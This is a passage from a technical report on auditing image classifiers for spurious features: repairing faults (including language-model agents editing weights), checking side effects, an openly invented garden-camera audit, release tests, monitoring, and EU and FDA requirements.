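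Methods with few settings are less affected because they offer fewer chances for a lucky result. Delzer and Bender suggest this is one reason Group DRO gave steady but moderate gains. CFKD selects by feedback accuracy instead of group accuracy. Feedback accuracy is the share of generated validation images in which the teacher agrees that the object has really changed. For the other methods, the obvious remedy is more images from the rare groups. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error falls from 35 percentage points with two images to 7 with 50.

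### Letting an agent edit the weights

In Li and colleagues' tests on damaged models, agents could often undo faults that have an exact remedy, such as swapped colour channels, but a learned confusion has no such remedy. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can correct learned confusions by rewriting weights directly.

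For each repair, the agent received eight misclassified images with their correct labels and 64 reference images whose predictions should not change. It saw only the network's responses to the images, not the images themselves. It could test the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make eight edits, but could not train it. Five language models made more than 2,600 scored attempts in total, including trial runs.

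Some requests asked the agent to repair a confusion between two classes, or to correct misclassified sketches of one class. Others asked it to move a kind of image, such as one bird species, to a different class. The net score for a repair is

share of the targeted errors corrected − share of other correct predictions spoiled

measured on new images. An agent that corrects 75% of the targeted errors and spoils 5% of the other predictions scores 0.70.

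| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, all nine settings | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Prepared networks, all nine settings | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary networks, five repair settings | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Prepared networks, five repair settings | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The last two rows average the published results, excluding the four settings in which the agent moved images to a new class. To prepare a network, a program repeatedly simulated an edit to the final layer during training, measured the resulting errors, and adjusted all the weights so that similar edits would work better. This helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. For a confusion in a 30-class version of ImageNet, Astra scored 0.79 on the prepared network and 0.46 on the ordinary one, while Opus scored 0.74 and 0.44. However, preparation can't help someone who has to repair a network that is already trained.

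Agents nearly always edited the final layer. Astra changed its weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. A typical edit by Opus changed the class weights of the wrong class y and the right class t in opposite directions:

new wₜ = wₜ + β · d, new w_y = w_y − β · d

Here d picks out the features that differ most between the misclassified images and the reference images, and β sets the size of the change. If the errors are fountains labelled "fireboat", d might represent water jets. The edit would then make jets count for "fountain" and against "fireboat", which would correct the fountains but could make the network misclassify some real fireboats.

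The first edit achieved most of the improvement but lowered overall accuracy by about 5 to 10 points. Later edits recovered part of this, and the networks ended 3 to 4 points below where they started. That is a large loss for repairing one confusion, compared with the 0.7 points or less that SpuFix lost for hundreds of spurious components, though the tasks differ. The main comparison is between ways of training the network, so it doesn't show whether an agent does better than retraining the final layer on the same few images.

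On ImageNet, a loss of three points would mean 1,500 more errors among the validation images, as many images as 30 classes have altogether.

### Why removing a feature everywhere can do harm

The same internal feature often serves several classes. Switching off channel 361, which Achtibat and colleagues traced from a watermark on a safe, could make the network worse at recognising spider webs. Switching off the mountain feature that is spurious for "marmot" could make it worse at recognising volcanoes. P-ClArC carries this risk because it applies the same projection to images of every class.

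*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes applying the correction only when an image meets a set condition. For example, an explanation method first checks whether the watermark was relevant to the prediction. If it was, the later layers run again with the watermark suppressed. Otherwise, the prediction stands. This avoids changing predictions for images without the watermark, but the repair depends on the explanation method, which may raise false alarms or miss the watermark.

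A repair is easier to limit to one class when the fault lies in that class's weights. SpuFix limits the repair by design, RR-ClArC can do so by exempting the other classes, and a developer can retrain a single row of the final layer. Retraining a single row can still harm other classes if it raises the repaired class's score, because the classifier may then assign their images to that class.

### Checking the other classes

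The developer should compare the old and the repaired network on the same images, and look beyond the class that prompted the repair:

1. Before the repair, list the other classes that use the feature. Their class weights give a first indication, and Achtibat and colleagues' search for the classes in which a channel is most relevant gives a better one.
2. For every class, count the images that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Equal numbers leave per-class accuracy unchanged but may still conceal a new fault.
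3. Compare the precision of every class as well. If the network has stopped answering "fireboat" for fountains, it may have started answering "fountain" for fireboats.
4. Run both networks on spurious-only images and note the new labels. An empty feeder that is no longer a "hummingbird" must still receive one of the 1,000 labels, and if nearly all of them go to "bee", the fault has probably moved to another class.
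5. Measure the repaired class separately with and without the spurious feature. Some loss on pictures where the object is hardly visible is acceptable, but a loss on clear pictures means that the repair has removed core evidence.
6. Read the components of the repaired class score again, since the network may now rely on a different spurious feature or on traces of edited training images.

The developer should run these checks on images other than those used to choose the repair. The developer already has a short list of classes from the first step, so they can collect new images for those classes instead of relying on ImageNet's 50 per class. If accuracy on "volcano" drops after a repair to "marmot", the developer can undo the change to the shared feature and instead lower that feature's weight in the "marmot" row.

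## Planning the audit, setting release tests and keeping watch afterwards

Inspecting every class with every method would take months for a classifier with 1,000 classes, so a team has to decide where to start, how much time to spend and what results would justify a release. It should make these decisions before it sees the findings, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose release criteria that the network already meets.

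### Which classes to inspect first

A class deserves early inspection for any of these reasons:

- Errors on it are costly, as when a network labels a melanoma benign.
- Its accuracy or precision is low, or it has too few test images to tell.
- Its pictures share the same surroundings, such as the water around snorkels.
- Its pictures come from few sources. The watermark on the horse pictures came from a single online archive.

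The last two reasons apply even to a class with perfect test accuracy, because the test images probably repeat the same coincidence.

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) rank risks using a method borrowed from engineering in *The medical algorithmic audit*. Auditors score each possible failure for its severity, its likelihood and how easily someone would notice it, then combine the scores into a "risk priority number". In the paper's example, severity runs from 1 (minor) to 4 (possible injury or death), and likelihood from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The number only ranks risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value of it as safe.

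It also makes sense to inspect a few classes chosen at random. If these are faulty as often as the classes at the top of the list, the ranking isn't working.

### When to stop, and who should judge

Work on one class can stop when the team has tested every suspicion on fresh images and either confirmed or dropped it. For a large classifier, random classes also give a stopping rule. If a method detects a share d of planted faults and finds nothing in n randomly chosen classes, then with 95% confidence the share of faulty classes is at most about

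3 / (n · d)

With 60 classes and a detection rate of 80%, the limit is about 6%, or 60 classes in 1,000. This limit applies only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

Judging the findings often takes knowledge of the subject. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) grouped errors on chest X-rays and used a program to find words that were unusually common in the reports on misclassified images. In one test, the planted fault affected frontal views, but the word that stood out was "portable". Only someone who knows that portable X-rays are usually frontal would see the connection.

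At least two people should independently judge every finding, including any that another reviewer considered harmless. Anyone who relabels images should do so without seeing the network's predictions.

### An invented audit of 20 classes

All details and numbers in this case are invented. A company sells garden cameras with a classifier that assigns each photograph of an animal to one of 20 classes. The team has 400 labelled test photographs per class. It uses half of them for the inspection and keeps the other half sealed for the final comparison. It allows 48 hours of people's time:

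| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| First table and intervals | 2 |
| Relabelling suspicious classes | 3 |
| Reading score components of all 20 classes, two people | 1 |
| Splitting weak classes and collecting fresh photographs of them | 8 |
| Collecting photographs to test spurious features | 12 |
| Checking the method on planted faults | 8 |
| Repair and comparison | 10 |
| Writing the record | 4 |

Reading components is quick, as it was for Neuhaus and colleagues, but collecting photographs takes far longer. Even the large OpenImages collection had too few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so they also searched the photo site Flickr.

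The first table shows an average accuracy of 94%, or 3,760 correct answers out of 4,000. The last column gives the number of photographs of other animals that received the label.

| Class | Correct, of 200 | Wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | 190 | 10 |
| Blackbird | 188 | 13 |
| Blue tit | 195 | 6 |
| Cat | 188 | 15 |
| Deer | 196 | 5 |
| Dog | 187 | 17 |
| Fox | 178 | 9 |
| Frog | 184 | 17 |
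| Hedgehog | 200 | 3 |
| Magpie | 197 | 6 |
| Mouse | 185 | 18 |
| Rabbit | 191 | 9 |
| Rat | 182 | 16 |
| Robin | 196 | 6 |
| Squirrel | 193 | 8 |
| Starling | 188 | 11 |
| Stoat | 180 | 30 |
| Toad | 183 | 16 |
| Weasel | 166 | 17 |
| Woodpigeon | 193 | 8 |

The suspected fault in the weasel class was a label problem. The network classified 26 of the 200 photographs labelled "weasel" as stoats. The two animals look alike and volunteers had supplied the labels, so a mammal specialist relabelled all 400 photographs from both classes. The specialist found that 30 of the "weasels" were stoats and 12 of the "stoats" were weasels. Scored against the corrected labels, the network recognised 172 of 182 weasels (95%) and 203 of 218 stoats (93%), and the team kept the corrections. Checking only the network's errors would have made the result too favourable, because such a check can only turn errors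 into correct answers.

The fox class has a weak subgroup. The network recognises 156 of 160 foxes photographed by day, but only 22 of 40 photographed at night in infrared light, which produces grey pictures. The team collects 200 new infrared photographs of foxes, and the network gets 116 right (58%, interval 51% to 65%). It may rely on the orange coat. When the team turns the daytime pictures grey, the network recognises only 121 of the 160 foxes, while the same change lowers the share of badgers it recognises by just three percentage points.

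The "hedgehog" class has a perfect test score, but the team inspects it because nine tenths of its training pictures came from one rescue group, whose members put out food in bowls. One component of the "hedgehog" score produces a picture of a bowl. The test set has no pictures of other animals at bowls, so it can't show whether this matters. The team collects 100 photographs of cats, rats and foxes eating from bowls, and the network labels 43 of them "hedgehog". It gives that label to one of 100 similar photographs without a bowl.

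In the remaining classes the team finds no further faults. Its method detected eight of ten planted objects, so this is only moderately reassuring.

### Setting the release tests

Before starting the repair, the team writes down three release tests.

The first is a floor for each class. The lower end of the 95% interval for its accuracy must be at least 85%, which requires 180 correct answers out of 200 (90%). With 1,000 images per class, about 87% would be enough, so teams have a reason to test more images. The floor could be higher for classes where errors are more serious.

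The second limits each class to a net loss of five correct answers out of 200. The limit is fixed because a rule that blocked only statistically significant losses would be easier to pass with fewer images. But a fixed limit can raise false alarms. If a repair changes the outcome on ten images per class, with gains and losses equally likely, each class has a 5.5% chance of a net loss of six or more, so on average about one class in 20 would exceed the limit by chance. Any class that exceeds it therefore gets a second test on 400 new photographs, whose result is final.

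The third test uses 100 spurious-only images, which show other animals at bowls. The network may label at most 5 of them "hedgehog". The team keeps this set permanently and tests every later version on it. Theephotographs must never enter the training data, and they should come from different gardens than the pictures used for the repair. The test gradually loses its value if developers use the same 100 pictures to choose between many versions, so the team plans to replace some of the pictures every year.

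### The repair and the comparison

The team retrains the final layer with 300 extra infrared photographs of foxes and 200 of other animals at bowls. On the inspection images, correct answers for "badger" fall from 190 to 171 because the network now labels many badgers photographed at night as "fox". The team adds infrared photographs of badgers and retrains. This version passes on the inspection images, so the team opens the sealed photographs, in which the specialist has also relabelled the stoats and weasels.

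| Class | Correct before, of 200 | Lost | Gained | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badger | 191 | 4 | 2 | 189 |
| Blackbird | 187 | 2 | 3 | 188 |
| Blue tit | 194 | 1 | 1 | 194 |
| Cat | 186 | 4 | 5 | 187 |
| Deer | 195 | 1 | 2 | 196 |
| Dog | 188 | 8 | 2 | 182 |
| Fox | 180 | 2 | 13 | 191 |
| Frog | 185 | 2 | 2 | 185 |
| Hedgehog | 199 | 3 | 0 | 196 |
| Magpie | 196 | 1 | 0 | 195 |
| Mouse | 184 | 3 | 4 | 185 |
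| Rabbit | 192 | 2 | 1 | 191 |
| Rat | 183 | 3 | 5 | 185 |
| Robin | 195 | 0 | 1 | 196 |
| Squirrel | 194 | 2 | 2 | 194 |
| Starling | 187 | 3 | 2 | 186 |
| Stoat | 187 | 3 | 2 | 186 |
| Toad | 182 | 3 | 3 | 182 |
| Weasel | 188 | 2 | 3 | 189 |
| Woodpigeon | 192 | 1 | 2 | 193 |

Every class is above the floor. "Dog" has lost six correct answers, one more than the limit allows, so the team tests it again. On 400 new photographs of dogs, the old network gets 375 right and the new one 371, a loss of one percentage point, which is within the limit. In all three hedgehog pictures that the new network no longer gets right, the bowl hides most of the animal.

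Wrong "hedgehog" labels have fallen from 43 to 4 on the 100 photographs of other animals at bowls, and accuracy on the 200 new infrared images of foxes has risen from 58% to 84%. Average accuracy has risen only from 94.6% to 94.8%, so anyone checking only the average would hardly have noticed either repair.

### Watching the classifier after release

Once the cameras are in use, nobody labels most of the photographs, but the company can still count how often the network predicts each class. The share of predictions that go to one class is

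q = s · a + (1 − s) · f

where s is the true share of that animal, a is the network's accuracy on it, and f is the share of other photographs that wrongly receive its label. Suppose 5% of photographs show hedgehogs, accuracy is 98% and f is 1%. The network then predicts "hedgehog" for 5.85% of photographs. If f doubles, perhaps because customers buy a new kind of bowl, the share rises to 6.8%.

With 10,000 photographs a week, the standard error is about 0.23 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard errors would detect the rise. But q would also reach 6.8% if f stayed the same and hedgehogs rose from 5% to 6% of photographs. After an alarm, the company therefore needs to look at the photographs to find out whether f has changed. Because hedgehogs hibernate, it should compare each week with the same season in earlier years. It should also count a burst of photographs from one camera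 only once.

This kind of monitoring misses faults that existed at release, because they are already part of the normal share. It also misses errors that two classes exchange in equal numbers, since neither share changes. Rare faults change the share too little to distinguish from normal variation. If 0.5% of photographs show another animal at a bowl, and the network labels 43% of them "hedgehog", the "hedgehog" share rises by only 0.2 points.

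Someone should therefore also label a random sample each month. Checking fifty photographs that the network labelled "hedgehog" gives a rough estimate of precision. Finding missed hedgehogs is harder, because it requires a sample from all the other predictions, and very few of those photographs will show a hedgehog.

Where true labels are unavailable, Liu and colleagues suggest using weaker evidence, such as user feedback and registers of harmful incidents, and stating its limitations. They also describe "hard stop" thresholds, minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If performance falls below one, users withdraw the system immediately. In other cases, they advise weighing the harm of a sudden withdrawal against the harm of continued use.

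### Published audit procedures

The medical algorithmic audit has five stages. Auditors define what the system is for, map how it could fail, collect documents and data, test the system, and decide what to do about the results. Testing includes looking for patterns in the errors, measuring accuracy on subgroups, and changing inputs to provoke failures. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed process. By that definition, the invented hedgehog class could contain many errors despite its score of 200 out of 200.

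Oakden-Rayner, Palmer and colleagues (2022) provide the worked example, an audit of a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Patients with abnormal bones or joints were unusually common among its errors. The auditors then labelled all such cases in the test data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. One possible response was to exclude these patients from the system's intended use, if further monitoring confirmed the problem. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group may leave it with worse care.

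*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) reports that the audit also found the network detected a smaller share of fractures than expected at the preset score threshold. Release tests should therefore use the same threshold and software as the product.

The medical audit requires less access than class inspection. Liu and colleagues give the training data low priority, because errors on training data reveal little about errors in use, and they expect most of the benefit to come from running the system on new cases. Running the system is enough for subgroup tests and tests on spurious-only images, but reading the components of a class score requires the network's weights and the class's training images. An outside auditor can ask for a description of where each class's images came from, which would have been enough to raise suspicion about the hedgehogs.

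Who should carry out such audits remains an open question. The work requires both computing and clinical skills, which standard medical courses don't teach together. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers and users do it jointly, since developers can retrain the model and users can change how they use it.

### What official rules ask for in 2026

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation must give the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It must also describe relevant changes to the system and foreseeable unintended outcomes, and include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people and a plan for monitoring after release.

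The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in more circumstances to detect bias, if this is strictly necessary.

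The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends reporting performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity and severity of disease, as well as by site and the equipment that collected the data. It also recommends giving a confidence interval for every performance estimate and describing all known limitations in the device's labelling. The guidance isn't binding and is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

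The FDA also has final guidance on plans for future changes to AI devices, in a version issued on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes which changes a company will make and how it will assess them. Release tests written before a repair would fit well in one. This guidance isn't legally enforceable either.

Both the EU list and the FDA draft focus on groups of people and conditions of use. Neither explicitly calls for spurious-only images, so a company could report good accuracy for every patient group and still miss a harmful spurious feature. If the company knows of such a feature, it seems to belong under foreseeable unintended outcomes in the EU documentation and known limitations in the US labelling.

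### What the audit record should contain

The report of a medical algorithmic audit includes the risk ranking, the datasets, the test results, the planned remedies and the final decisions. To let another person repeat an inspection by class, the record also needs:

- The exact model file, the software version, the preparation of the images, and the order of the class list.
- The source of every image, who labelled it, and whether the team used it for training, inspection, repair or the final comparison.
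- The full confusion matrix in counts, and both networks' predictions for every image.
- The order of inspection with reasons, including the classes that nobody inspected.
- The method, settings and random seeds for each class, with each judge's separate verdict.
- Suspicions that the team dropped, and the evidence against them.
- The search terms for spurious-only images, and whether any network's predictions influenced the selection.
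- The planted faults, with the numbers of detections and false alarms.
- The release tests and the date on which the team set them.
- Every repair the team tried, including those that failed.
- The monitoring limits, and the name of the person who responds to an alarm.

To check the record, the team can ask a colleague who took no part in the audit to use it to reproduce the result for one class. In the invented case, the colleague should find that the old network wrongly labelled 43 of the 100 photographs "hedgehog" and the new one wrongly labelled 4.
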